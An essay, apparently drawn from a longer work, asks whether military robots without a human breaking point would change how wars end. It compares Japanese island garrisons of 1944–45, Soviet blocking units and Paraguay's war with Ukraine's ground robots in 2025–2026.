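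Min, who recorded the battles of 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, objects to measuring progress by deaths. The counts can be unreliable, as historians' estimates for the Battle of Manila in 1945 run from 100,000 to 500,000 casualties, and a government may be willing to lose many men for a fortress it considers vital. He prefers to measure progress by who won and lost each objective. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of his research, *Fighting and Bargaining Across Two Centuries of International Conflict*, reports that negotiations are more likely to be sincere when the fighting strongly favours one side.

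The Russo-Japanese War shows how defeat can lead to talks even if the losing army does not collapse. According to *Time to Talk*, the introduction to Min's book, Tsar Nicholas II kept hoping for victory through a long series of defeats until the Battle of Mukden in early 1905, in which the two sides suffered more than 150,000 casualties. The Russian army retreated but could still fight. Japan, the winner, quietly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate that April, and the two governments made peace in September.

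Weisiger also found that when a war is going badly, especially in an autocracy, a new leader with no ties to the one who started it is more likely to take over, and that such a leader is more likely to end the war. This may be the main way a broken army affects policy. Military failure brought new governments to power in France in 1870, Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1918. But France's new leaders and Russia's Provisional Government kept fighting, so a change of leader does not guarantee peace.

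### How many wars end in compromise

More than half of wars seem to end in compromise. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* cites 60 percent for all wars, based on the Uppsala conflict data. In Min's data on wars between states, talks led directly to the end of 49 of the 92 wars, about 53 percent.

An agreement can still follow a collapse, as the armistice of 1918 and the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk did. Also, about three-quarters of the 189 periods of negotiation that Min identified did not end the war. Talks that the warring governments sought themselves ended the war about a third of the time, compared with about one time in seven for talks that resulted from outside pressure.

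Civil wars are different. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives these figures from the Correlates of War data for the period since 1946:

| Type of war | Number | Average battle deaths | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between states | 38 | 93,334 | 2.1 years |
| Civil | 191 | 20,858 | 3.5 years |

Wars between states are far more likely than civil wars to end in a negotiated peace. A larger share of civil wars therefore end because one side wins or the fighting dies down. When one side wins a civil war, the collapse of the loser's forces probably matters more often than it does in wars between states, because a defeated government or rebel group has no separate country to withdraw to.

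Losing governments often stop fighting well before their armies are destroyed. Park (2016), in *Deciding on Defeat*, argues that they do so when their leaders feel a high degree of strategic vulnerability. An army that is breaking up would make them feel vulnerable, but so could an enemy landing near the capital or the loss of an ally.

### Which wars depended on it

Limited wars between states would probably change least. Austria in 1866 and Russia in 1905 made peace with armies that could have gone on fighting, because they expected to lose less by settling than by continuing. Replacing their soldiers with machines would not obviously have changed that, unless the machines were so cheap that continuing cost almost nothing.

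Wars of national survival might also end much as they do now. The Soviet government kept fighting when its armies broke, so armies that never broke would not have made it more stubborn. Such armies might have changed the course of the fighting, since divisions that held out in encirclements until the Germans destroyed them would have delayed the Germans longer and inflicted more casualties.

The long industrial war is an intermediate case. Germany was losing anyway in 1918, and its soldiers' surrenders seem to have ended the war sooner. We can only guess how much sooner, but the Allies' plans suggest at least several months. A few more months on the Western Front would have killed a great many people or, if robots had been fighting, destroyed a great many machines.

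Robot forces would make the most difference to how wars end when a government is more determined to fight than the people it sends. Russia in 1917 is the clearest example, and Afghanistan and Syria come close. In all three, soldiers had stopped believing that their government deserved to win or could win, and their refusal to fight ended a war or a regime that the leadership wanted to continue. Such governments would have the most to gain from machines, but they might not be able to keep them running, because they tend to be short of money, mechanics and dependable allies.

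## What happened when soldiers would not or could not give up

Russian soldiers in 1917 gave up before their government did. In a few other wars soldiers hardly gave up at all, some because they thought surrender was shameful and some because their own side would have shot them. These armies are the closest human equivalents of a force without a breaking point. The best-documented case is Japan in 1944 and 1945, where garrisons fought until nearly everyone was dead and the war ended when the emperor ordered his forces to stop fighting.

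### Saipan, Iwo Jima and Okinawa

The Japanese army taught its men that surrender was a disgrace under any circumstances. According to *Japan's Last Ditch Force*, only one organised Japanese unit, a small one in New Guinea, surrendered during the whole Pacific War. American forces took three heavily defended islands on the way to Japan, and each cost them more than the last:

| | Saipan, June–July 1944 | Iwo Jima, February–March 1945 | Okinawa, April–June 1945 |
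|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese garrison | About 30,000 | 21,000 to 23,000 | About 110,000, including local conscripts |
| Japanese dead | 23,811 counted | 20,000 to 22,000 | 92,000 to 110,000 |
| Prisoners | 1,734 | 1,083 | 7,401 |
| Americans killed or missing | 3,551 | 6,821 | 12,520 |
| Americans wounded | 13,061 | 19,217 | 36,631 |

The casualty figures for Saipan come from the U.S. Marine Corps history of the campaign, and most of those for Okinawa come from *The Battle Ends*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. The highest count of the dead on Okinawa plus the number of prisoners exceeds the size of the garrison, so that count probably includes some civilians. Prisoners made up about 5 to 7 percent of each garrison, and many were not combat soldiers. Nearly half of the prisoners on Saipan were Koreans, and 3,339 of those on Okinawa were unarmed labourers.

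How many casualties a garrison inflicted depended on more than its refusal to surrender. The CIA's *The Final Months of the War With Japan* gives the ratios Army planners worked out for President Truman in June 1945. For each American casualty, about five Japanese had died or been captured on Luzon in the Philippines, two on Okinawa and 1.25 on Iwo Jima. Japanese troops rarely surrendered in any of these places, so the difference must have come mostly from the terrain and how they fought.

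On Saipan the Japanese commander ordered a last mass charge on 7 July 1944. The three American battalions hit hardest had about 450 men killed. The Americans found 4,311 Japanese bodies in the area, though earlier shelling had killed some of these men. According to a U.S. Marine Corps monograph, Japanese officers studied the defeat and concluded that they needed defences in depth. The defenders of Iwo Jima and Okinawa mostly stayed in caves and tunnels, and the Americans had to destroy their positions one at a time. A commander with fearless robots could waste them in a mass charge, as on Saipan, or have them fight from dug-in positions, as the garrison of Iwo Jima did.

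The Japanese army on Okinawa did break in the end. During the first seventy days the Americans took fewer than four prisoners a day. By mid-June the Japanese had lost most of their best troops and had little artillery or communications left. Their discipline collapsed when they lost their last defensible hills, around 17 June. The Americans took 343 prisoners on 19 June and 977 the next day. In most armies a collapse spares many of the losing soldiers, but on Okinawa fewer than a third of the remaining soldiers chose to surrender, and Japanese deaths rose from about 1,000 a day to more than 4,000 on 21 June.

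These last fighters achieved little because they had no artillery, radios or common plan. In the final mop-up, from 23 to 30 June, 8,975 Japanese died and the Americans suffered 783 casualties. Robots that kept fighting after their force had lost its supplies and communications might be no more effective, unless each machine could still find targets by itself.

Whether soldiers surrendered also depended on what they believed. Officers told them that the Americans would kill prisoners. Some who surrendered said that others had wanted to but found no opportunity. On 17 June an American division stopped firing for an hour while interpreters appealed over loudspeakers. A few Japanese soldiers walked towards the lines, watched and left, and someone shot three holes in a loudspeaker. A captured Japanese sergeant, speaking from a boat offshore, had more success. He sometimes ordered the men hiding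 in the cliffs to come out, and they often obeyed because of his rank.

### What the battles did to American plans

The United States planned to invade Kyushu, Japan's southernmost main island, on 1 November 1945, and the plain around Tokyo in March 1946. Truman wanted to choose the course that would lose the fewest American lives, so his staffs had to estimate casualties. The committee that drafted the plans offered an "educated guess" of 132,500 to 220,000 American casualties, including 25,000 to 46,000 killed, depending on how much of Japan the troops had to take. Another planning staff deleted the figures before the paper reached the chiefs of staff. General MacArthur's headquarters expected 105,050 battle casualties in the first 90 days on southern Kyushu alone, but MacArthur then played down that number.

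At a meeting with Truman on 18 June, his advisers disagreed about which past battle to use as a guide. General Marshall, the Army chief of staff, presented a paper suggesting that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu should be no higher than on Luzon. Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, thought Okinawa a better comparison, and put American losses there at 35 percent of the force. Marshall replied that 766,700 men would take part in the Kyushu operation. At Leahy's rate, that would mean about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes do not show anyone making the calculation. Truman approved the preparations, but said he had hoped to prevent "an Okinawa from one end of Japan to the other".

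The forecasts soon looked too low. Marshall had told Truman to expect 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu by November. Intercepted messages showed that Japan had already put 534,000 there by 2 August.

In a letter of 21 July, the physicist William Shockley, who was advising the War Department, proposed a wider study of casualties (Ptak, 2009). He wanted to know whether nations in Japan's position had always behaved as their troops did in battle. If they had, he reasoned, the Americans would probably have to kill at least five to ten million Japanese and suffer 1.7 to 4 million casualties themselves. This estimate depended on the untested assumption that a population would fight to the death because its island garrisons had.

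The battles also brought Japanese cities within reach of American bombers. About a hundred B-29s flew from Saipan to attack Tokyo on 24 November 1944. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, firebombs killed roughly 100,000 people there, and by August the raids had burned large parts of more than 60 cities. Some American admirals and air generals hoped that bombing and a naval blockade would make an invasion unnecessary. The atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and the one that struck Nagasaki on 9 August had killed somewhere between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

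Japanese soldiers' refusal to surrender can explain at most part of why the Americans burned Japan's cities. Fear of more battles like Okinawa certainly made alternatives to invasion more attractive. But the Allies had also bombed Hamburg and Dresden, although German soldiers were surrendering in large numbers.

### Where historians disagree

Historians dispute how many casualties Truman expected from an invasion. After the war he said that advisers had warned him of up to a million American dead or wounded. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima Revisited*, revisionist historians dismissed such statements as justifications after the fact, without archival support. Barton Bernstein, for example, pointed to the planners' much lower estimates of at most 46,000 killed. D. M. Giangreco answered in 2003 with evidence that Truman had seen very high figures, including an estimate of 500,000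 to a million possible American dead in a memorandum by former president Herbert Hoover. Low and high estimates circulated at the same time, so both sides can be right about the documents. It is harder to establish which estimates Truman believed and whether he would have used the bomb in any case.

Nobody can know how many casualties the invasion would have caused. The historian Jonathan Parshall, quoted in Stars and Stripes (2025), thinks American casualties would have been "horrific" and millions of Japanese civilians would have died. Others think Japan would have given up before the landings. The US government's Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion.

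Historians also disagree about what persuaded Japan to surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria a few hours later. Until then the Japanese government had hoped Moscow would help it negotiate better terms. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa gives the Soviet attack more weight than the bombs, while Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give the bombs more weight. The emperor's words can support either reading. In his broadcast to the nation on 15 August he mentioned a cruel new bomb, but in his message to the armed forces two days later he mentioned the Soviet entry into the war and not the bomb.

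In none of these explanations did Japan stop because its troops had lost the will to fight. Hasegawa argues that the decisive change was the loss of a diplomatic hope, while Frank and Asada argue that it was a shock to the leadership from weapons the troops could do nothing about.

### An order from the top

When Saipan fell, informed Japanese almost unanimously concluded that the war was lost, and General Tojo's government resigned on 18 July 1944. The war lasted another thirteen months. By 1945 the army's leaders no longer expected victory, but they thought so many Americans would die invading Kyushu that the United States would offer better terms.

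In bargaining theory terms, the two sides largely agreed about who was stronger but disagreed about how much the Americans would endure. Japan's best evidence about American endurance was its troops who died at their posts. An army that was surrendering in large numbers could hardly have sustained the plan.

On 9 August the six men who directed the war split evenly. Three would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position, and the other three wanted further conditions, such as no occupation or only a limited one. The emperor sided with the first group that night and again on 14 August. Officers who opposed his decision murdered the commander of the Imperial Guard division and occupied the palace overnight, looking for the recording of his surrender broadcast. The coup failed because the army command in Tokyo refused to join.

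At that moment Japan had nearly seven million men under arms, and most of them had not been defeated. The commander in China, who had about a million men, objected that such an army could not simply surrender. The emperor sent members of his family to the main overseas commands to ensure that the generals obeyed, and they did. Fighting against the Soviet army in Manchuria and the Kuril Islands went on for days, partly because the Soviets kept advancing and partly because the order was slow to arrive. Otherwise, almost the entire force laid down its weapons within weeks on the orders of its own commanders, after millions of leaflets had failed to persuade soldiers to surrender.

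Some Japanese soldiers never got the order to surrender in 1945 or did not believe it. *The Battle Ends* mentions a colonel on Okinawa who hid in caves with 400 to 450 men and surrendered on 29 August. On Saipan, Captain Sakae Oba brought 46 men out of the hills in December 1945, after receiving a written order from a Japanese general. Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, thought leaflets and newspapers were enemy tricks. He and his few companions killed about thirty islanders over the years. He gave up in March 1974, when his wartime commander came and read him orders to stop fighting. Shoichi Yokoi, however, who came out of the jungle on Guam in 1972, had known for about twenty years that the war was over but was afraid or ashamed to return.

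The Japanese case supports both sides of the argument about robots. Pessimists can point out that soldiers who would not surrender made every island bloodier, gave the government a reason to continue after it knew it had lost, and strengthened the American case for attacking cities. Those who expect wars to end as before can reply that the government stopped the war with most of its army intact, and that the same obedience that had made the soldiers so hard to beat also made the ceasefire hold. Both arguments are sound, so obedient forces seem to make the end of a war depend even more than usual on a few leaders, who in Tokyo were evenly divided until the emperor intervened.

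### Soldiers who feared their own side

Most Japanese soldiers were to some degree willing to die, because of training, belief and pressure from their comrades. The Soviet Union relied much more openly on threats. From the autumn of 1941, Stalin had blocking companies of roughly 100 men each stationed behind infantry regiments to stop soldiers from running away. Officers of the NKVD, the security police, commanded these companies and could punish deserters without a court martial.

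Jason Lyall and Yuri Zhukov call this practice fratricidal coercion, meaning the threat or use of violence by military authorities against their own soldiers in wartime. To measure its effects, Lyall and Zhukov (2025), in *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, followed 1,048 Soviet divisions month by month from June 1941 to May 1945. They took the fate of each division's soldiers from millions of personnel records, and the number of NKVD officers in each division from the service histories of 25,079 officers. The average was ten officers, with a range from none to 243. In simplified form, they estimated

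$$y=\beta\log N+\text{controls}+\text{division}+\text{battle}+\text{month}.$$

Here $y$ is the share of a division's losses that month in one category, such as missing men, and $N$ is the number of NKVD officers. The last three terms adjust for the usual level of $y$ in each division, battle and month. So $\beta$ shows whether that share was higher or lower when a division had more NKVD officers than usual.

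Doubling the number of officers went with these changes:

| Outcome | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missing | −1.4 |
| Taken prisoner | −0.2 |
| Deserted | −0.06 |
| Killed | +0.52 |
| Received a medal for bravery | −0.34 |

For an average division, this meant about two fewer men missing and three more dead each month. Lyall and Zhukov use medals as a sign of initiative. They argue that fear makes soldiers behave more alike, so reluctant soldiers stay at their posts and eager ones stop doing more than they are ordered to.

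The numbers come from comparing divisions, and the NKVD sent more officers to those whose soldiers it thought likely to run. That should make the officers look less effective at preventing flight than they were, which strengthens the result on missing men. Deaths are harder to interpret, because the NKVD might also have sent more officers to divisions that expected heavy losses that month.

Two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in September and October 1941 show how the coercion worked. They were alike in size, equipment and chain of command, but the 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. In October, 33.9 percent of the 168th's recorded losses were killed and 3.7 percent were taken prisoner, compared with 18.9 percent and 20.2 percent for the 90th. The 90th's commanders avoided attacking because they feared that their soldiers would use an advance to slip away, and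 the division launched one counterattack in six weeks. The 168th attacked repeatedly, and its commander ordered several counterattacks without artillery preparation, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought the preparation was necessary.

That commander's behaviour may be the most useful detail for thinking about robots. His troops would go forward whatever happened, and he was careless with their lives. A commander whose units might refuse orders or fall apart has to plan attacks they can survive. A commander of robots would not have that limit and might be just as careless, although he would lose machines instead of men.

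Lyall and Zhukov then extended their study beyond the Soviet army to 526 land battles in 75 wars between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking units again had fewer missing soldiers and more killed and wounded, though there was no clear difference in prisoners. They also lost more of their own men for each enemy casualty. Of the belligerents that used blocking units, 27.8 percent won their wars and 42 percent lost, compared with 37.3 percent and 30 percent of those that did not. An army that is already losing is more likely to use blocking units, so the units may be more a result of losing than a cause of it.

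The Red Army's blocking units did not prevent the mass surrenders of 1941, but the Soviet Union still won the war. Lyall and Zhukov think that coercion increased the losses it took to win. They also warn against treating coercion as a sign that an army is about to collapse, since it can hold an army together, as they believe it does for Russia in Ukraine. But forcing soldiers not to break did not make them fight better on average. If the same were true of machines, an army that never ran would be better at holding ground but not generally better at killing the enemy. Machines would not lose their initiative out of fear, however, so the comparison may understate how well they would fight.

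### Paraguay, 1864–1870

Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay for more than five years under its president, Francisco Solano López. In an 1865 treaty, the allies had agreed to fight until they removed him. He met the Argentine president in September 1866 to discuss peace, but the allies demanded that he give up power, so he had little to gain from a settlement. He had hundreds of suspected traitors executed, including his own brother, and by 1869 he was sending boys into battle. The allies occupied the capital that January, but the war continued until 1 March 1870, when Brazilian cavalry caught up with López and killed him.

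Historians disagree about how many Paraguayans died, mainly because nobody knows how many there were before the war. Vera Blinn Reber estimated in 1988 that the country lost between 8.7 and 18.5 percent of its population. In 1999 Thomas Whigham and Barbara Potthast used a newly found census from 1870 to estimate a loss of 60 to 69 percent, but other scholars have challenged their figure for the pre-war population. Even the lowest estimate would be a catastrophe, and hunger and disease probably killed many more people than the fighting did.

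Paraguay is the worst example of what the pessimists fear, a leader who would not stop fighting and a population that could not make him. Robots might have spared the boys López sent to fight, but only if Paraguay could have built or bought robots, and the allied blockade made it very hard to import weapons during the war.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

The Japanese, Soviets and Paraguayans felt the deaths of their soldiers. Paraguay could not replace its men at all, and Japan could not replace the army it lost on Okinawa in time for the planned invasion. A government whose robots fight to the last loses equipment, which its factories may replace. It would not face the grief and shortage of men that follow the destruction of a garrison and can give a government reasons to stop fighting.

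The Japanese soldiers' willingness to die also frightened their enemies. Shockley and others treated it as evidence of how the whole nation would behave. A robot that defends a cave until a flamethrower destroys it is following instructions, so its conduct doesn't show whether the people who sent it would fight to the death too. An attacker who had destroyed a country's robots might therefore be less afraid to invade than the Americans were after Okinawa. But much of the American dread came from their own 49,151 battle casualties on Okinawa, and robots in the same caves could have caused as many.

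Strachan notes that people still admire the Spartans who died at Thermopylae, but that the Allies regarded Japanese soldiers who would not surrender as fanatical and even sub-human. This contempt probably made it easier to accept the burning of Japanese cities. Soldiers fighting robots would have less reason to see the people who sent them this way, unless they hated those people for sending machines, as Roff expects.

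## Do robot forces have breaking points of their own?

Robots could end up like the last Japanese defenders of Okinawa, who were still willing to fight but had little left to fight with. A machine that feels no fear still stops when its battery runs out, it loses its signal or its operator is killed. Some of these failures would stop many machines at once, like a rout among soldiers, while others would wear a force down over months.

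| What stops the machines | How quickly | What gets them going again |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, or the loss of a satellite service | In seconds, for every machine on the link | A new frequency, a cable, or software that can finish the task alone |
| Flat batteries or no ammunition | In hours or days, usually one machine at a time | Recharging and reloading, if the crew can reach the machine |
| Breakdowns | Gradually | Mechanics and spare parts |
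| Loss of operators | Suddenly if the enemy hits a control post, gradually if operators tire | New operators, after training |
| A commander who wants to save his equipment | As soon as he gives the order | Another order |
| A withdrawal rule in the software | Suddenly, if many machines carry the same rule | Whatever condition the rule sets |
| Production that falls behind losses | Over months | More factories, parts and money |

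Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, the first war in which both sides have used ground robots in large numbers. The figures come mostly from the Ukrainian government or the units that run the robots, and both have reasons to make the robots look good.

### Who steers the robots

People still steer most ground robots by remote control. According to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the robots have some autonomous functions, mainly for particular tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. In UNITED24 Media's *This Ukrainian AI robot just captured three Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid claims that one of its armed robots can detect and track targets by itself while a person supervises from a distance.

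Drones are more autonomous in the air than robots are on the ground. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) explains that Russia's Lancet attack drones match camera images to stored maps on the final approach, and Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that both sides increasingly fly fully autonomous drones. Driving autonomously is harder, because even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground between the armies. Ukraine also limits autonomy by choice. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, says in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and old people still live where the army is fighting.

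In Ukraine, operators have controlled almost all robot combat on the ground, while an unknown but growing share of aerial strikes has been autonomous. The war is therefore a much better guide to remotely piloted forces than to autonomous ones.

### The robot that held for 45 days

In the summer of 2025, according to Ukraine's Third Army Corps, one robot defended a road junction against repeated Russian attacks for 45 days. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Aerial drones watched the approaches, and the robot's operator, about 10 kilometres away, opened fire when they confirmed a threat. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news agency ArmyInform, reports that the Russians never took the position and that the unit lost nobody.

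The robot could not stay there for 45 days without a break. Its company commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider that it needed servicing every two days, by a crew about 4 kilometres from the line of contact (Charter97, 2026). Each service took about four hours at first, and two hours after the unit had bought more batteries. About 22 services in 45 days would have put the robot out of action for 44 to 88 hours, or 4 to 8 percent of the time, not counting travel. The robot also moved between positions when headquarters asked. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drone With Machine Gun Defends Frontline Position Solo* describes it as going out to the sector daily, which suggests even more frequent trips.

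The claim probably means that the Russians failed to take a position that one robot covered most of the time, with drones overhead. This is still impressive, since nobody on the Ukrainian side had to sit in a trench there. But it is not evidence of superhuman endurance, because some Ukrainian infantrymen have spent more than 100 days in a single position.

A spokesperson for the corps told Washington Technology that there is "never enough" battery charge or ammunition, and that the usual remedy is a bigger battery or two to four batteries per robot. Robots depend on crews to recharge and reload them, and those crews are easier targets than the robots. If Russian drones had kept the crew from reaching the Droid for a few days, it would have stopped firing without being hit, whereas soldiers can keep shooting for some time after they run out of food.

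### Losing the signal

Jamming is the closest robot equivalent of a rout, because it can stop a whole group of machines at once. According to RAND, an operator can lose a robot when enemy jamming, bad weather or a hill blocks the radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and an explosion or rough ground can cut it.

Ukraine has responded to jamming by using Starlink, a satellite internet service that switches quickly between frequencies and is much harder to jam than ordinary radio. Noone quotes Robert Tollast, of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, who says Starlink made the newer robot attacks possible but is "not impervious". In February 2026 Starlink blocked the Russian military from using its terminals, so one company's decision cut off a communications link along the whole front, as jammers try to do. Russia's own jamming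 systems are expensive and as big as a truck, and Ukrainian drone pilots have repeatedly destroyed them, but Russia is working with China on other ways to block the service. If they find a cheap one, Ukraine's ground robots could lose much of their value within days.

Software determines what a machine does after it loses its signal. Small attack drones can circle and reconnect after a short interruption, according to Defense One. Ground robots need constant attention because they cannot yet navigate reliably by themselves. Many civilian drones fly back to their starting point when the signal fails or the battery runs low. A military programmer could write similar rules for a whole force, such as an order to withdraw once it has lost 30 percent of its machines.

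A rule that made robots withdraw after a set number of losses would be a true casualty threshold, of the kind that Clark looked for in infantry battalions and did not find. It would also be a weakness, because an enemy who worked out the number could destroy that many machines and make the rest leave together, in better order than a routed battalion but just as suddenly. A programmer could avoid this by varying the number or leaving out the rule, but the force would then lose more machines in hopeless fights.

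### How fast machines run out

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counts the missions its ground robots complete. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*) and reached 31,398 in October (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*).

These numbers are a poor measure of combat. The great majority of the missions are supply runs, and most of the rest evacuate wounded soldiers. By early September Ukrainian troops had carried out only dozens of assault missions with armed robots, out of more than 111,000 missions in all. Farrell explains that units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment. The ministry's total therefore excludes missions that failed because a robot broke down, lost its signal or hit a mine, and units have some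 reason to overstate their successes.

A soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said his unit had used one machine for 18 trips in a month, nearly five hours each. If that pace is typical, 31,398 missions in a month would need roughly 1,750 robots. Noone puts Ukraine's fleet at several thousand, so a large part of it may be charging, under repair or waiting for work.

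Ukraine's two counts of Russian ground robot losses do not agree. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 in 2026, but the General Staff's own tally since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). One count may include robots that were damaged but recoverable, or the same robot twice. Ukraine also says the losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, the robot force is being gradually exhausted rather than collapsing, and people have to go back to the dangerous work that machines had taken over.

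Large losses need not exhaust a country that can build quickly. *Ghost in the Machine* cites RUSI's estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 aerial drones a month in 2023. President Zelensky then set a target of a million drones for 2024. That is about 83,000 a month, more than eight times the estimated rate of loss.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack by 28 armed ground robots of Ukraine's Third Army Corps near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight were rolling bombs. *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, reports the Russian claim that reconnaissance spotted the group and that attack drones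 and bomb-dropping drones beat it off. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won.

This is about as close as the war has come to a battle between machines, although people steered the robots. No one on the attacking side feared for their life, but the attack failed, and in Clark's terms that was still a breakpoint. Defense Express does not report how many robots were wrecked, so it is unclear whether the operators drove on until none were left or turned some back.

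There was little reason to turn the 28 robots round. Kryzhanivska puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so all 28 would cost between $280,000 and $840,000, not counting the weapons. A single modern tank costs several million. Axe thinks the defeat will hardly matter, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. But commanders hold back machines they cannot easily replace. Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol in 2023, after Ukrainian missiles and sea drones hit several ships, partly to protect the crews and partly to protect the ships themselves. Cheap robots are therefore more likely than expensive ones to fight to the last, and a force of a few expensive robots might break rather early.

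Robots that reach an enemy trench may still be unable to take it. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a visit to NC13, the company that ran the 45-day robot. NC13's machines struggle with obstacles and cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can, so the attack still depends on human soldiers, who can break.

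### The people at the controls

On 18 September 2026 the Third Army Corps said that Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, had left the sector between Lyman and Borova after heavy losses. NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) repeats the claim. If it is true, a unit that fights with machines broke much as an infantry battalion does, withdrawing after losing too much. The corps did not separate lost drones from lost operators. It claimed to have destroyed more than 12,000 Russian drones in the first phase of its offensive, but drones are easier to replace than their operators.

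Training operators is slow, especially for ground robots. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology it is a misconception that any drone pilot can operate one, because ground operators have to understand terrain and face many more obstacles. According to RAND, remote control does not greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, although an operator survives the loss of his robot and can use what he learned on the next one. A force could therefore have plenty of robots and still stop fighting because it had run short of trained operators.

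Most research on the strain of operating military robots concerns American pilots of large drones. Otto and Webber (2013) compared 709 of them with more than 5,000 pilots of crewed aircraft in the US Air Force and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences between the groups. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators. About 4 percent had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10 to 18 percent usually reported for troops returning from deployment.

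These results suggest that Salinas is right that killing from a distance harms operators, but that it harms fewer people than fighting at close range. The studies measured symptoms rather than refusals to fly, and the Americans worked from bases that no enemy could reach. A Ukrainian or Russian operator may sit 10 kilometres from the front while the other side's drones look for him, so he probably still feels some of the fear that soldiers feel in a trench. But he doesn't have to hold a line under fire, and one frightened operator is less likely to spread panic along a whole front than a platoon running down a road.

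### Operation Vivaldi

The Third Army Corps has made the largest claims for robots in an offensive. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was attacking in the north of the Donetsk region, in an operation it called Vivaldi. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive* reports that in the second phase, heavy bomber drones landed armed ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines, which the corps called a world first. In the third phase, troops packed two old armoured personnel carriers with explosives and drove them by remote control into the Russian rear. The corps says that the Russians mistook them for reinforcements and that the explosions destroyed a command and communications post.

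The corps also says that it captured more than 250 Russians in the third phase. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) relays Kyiv's account that the robots and explosive carriers led to the capture. The corps' chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, gave NV a different emphasis. He said the Russians were completely surrounded, without a proper supply of food or water. Some drank their own urine, and units shot at each other over a can of meat. Their commanders had told them that the vehicles they could hear were Russian and that they were safely in the rear. Many then surrendered in organised groups with their officers, as German units had in 1918.

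Hunger, thirst and encirclement would explain these surrenders without any robots. The landing of robots behind the lines also belonged to the second phase, and the prisoners to the third. Robots may still have helped to close the ring, but so did several other things:

- Ukrainian air defence and electronic warfare kept Russian reconnaissance drones from seeing the attack coming.
- Artillery and aerial drones hit command posts, supply routes, river crossings and reserves.
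- According to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine outfoxes Russia near Donetsk's fortress belt with Soviet BTR-60s*, Russia had used up its reserves against a feint.

*Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, gives most weight to the contest between drones. Ukrainian armoured vehicles reached heavily fortified Russian positions without coming under drone attack, which suggests that Ukraine had already knocked out the drones or the systems that supported them. If so, the Russian machines failed first, and the soldiers who relied on them gave way afterwards.

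Accounts of the operation differ on dates and territory. Fahmy (2026), in *Ukraine airdrops killer robots behind enemy lines*, says it began in May, ended in September and retook 48 square miles, or about 124 square kilometres. She also credits the robots with all 3,000 Russian losses claimed by then. Two days later, the corps announced the results of the third phase, which brought its total to 176 square kilometres. Most of the difference in territory comes from when each count stopped. The corps describes 75 of the 176 square kilometres as cleared rather than liberated, which probably means that Russian soldiers had infiltrated the ground but did not firmly hold it. Crediting the robots with every casualty is much harder to defend, because artillery, aerial drones and infantry were also involved.

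If robots had held the Russian positions during the siege, they would not have fought over canned meat or believed a false report about where they were. But not needing food helps a surrounded force only if it has a power supply. If the robots had needed servicing as often as the 45-day Droid, they would have begun to shut down after about two days, probably well before the soldiers gave up.

### When people face machines

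Robots may make the soldiers facing them break sooner. Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes a July 2025 attack in which remote-controlled robots, each carrying about 30 kilograms of explosives, drove at a Russian trench while aerial drones attacked from above. One robot blew itself up and the others held back. A piece of cardboard then appeared over the trench with a message that the men wanted to surrender, and two Russians walked out. In January 2026, three more surrendered to an armed Droid robot near Lyman. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* counts surrenders to aerial and ground machines together.

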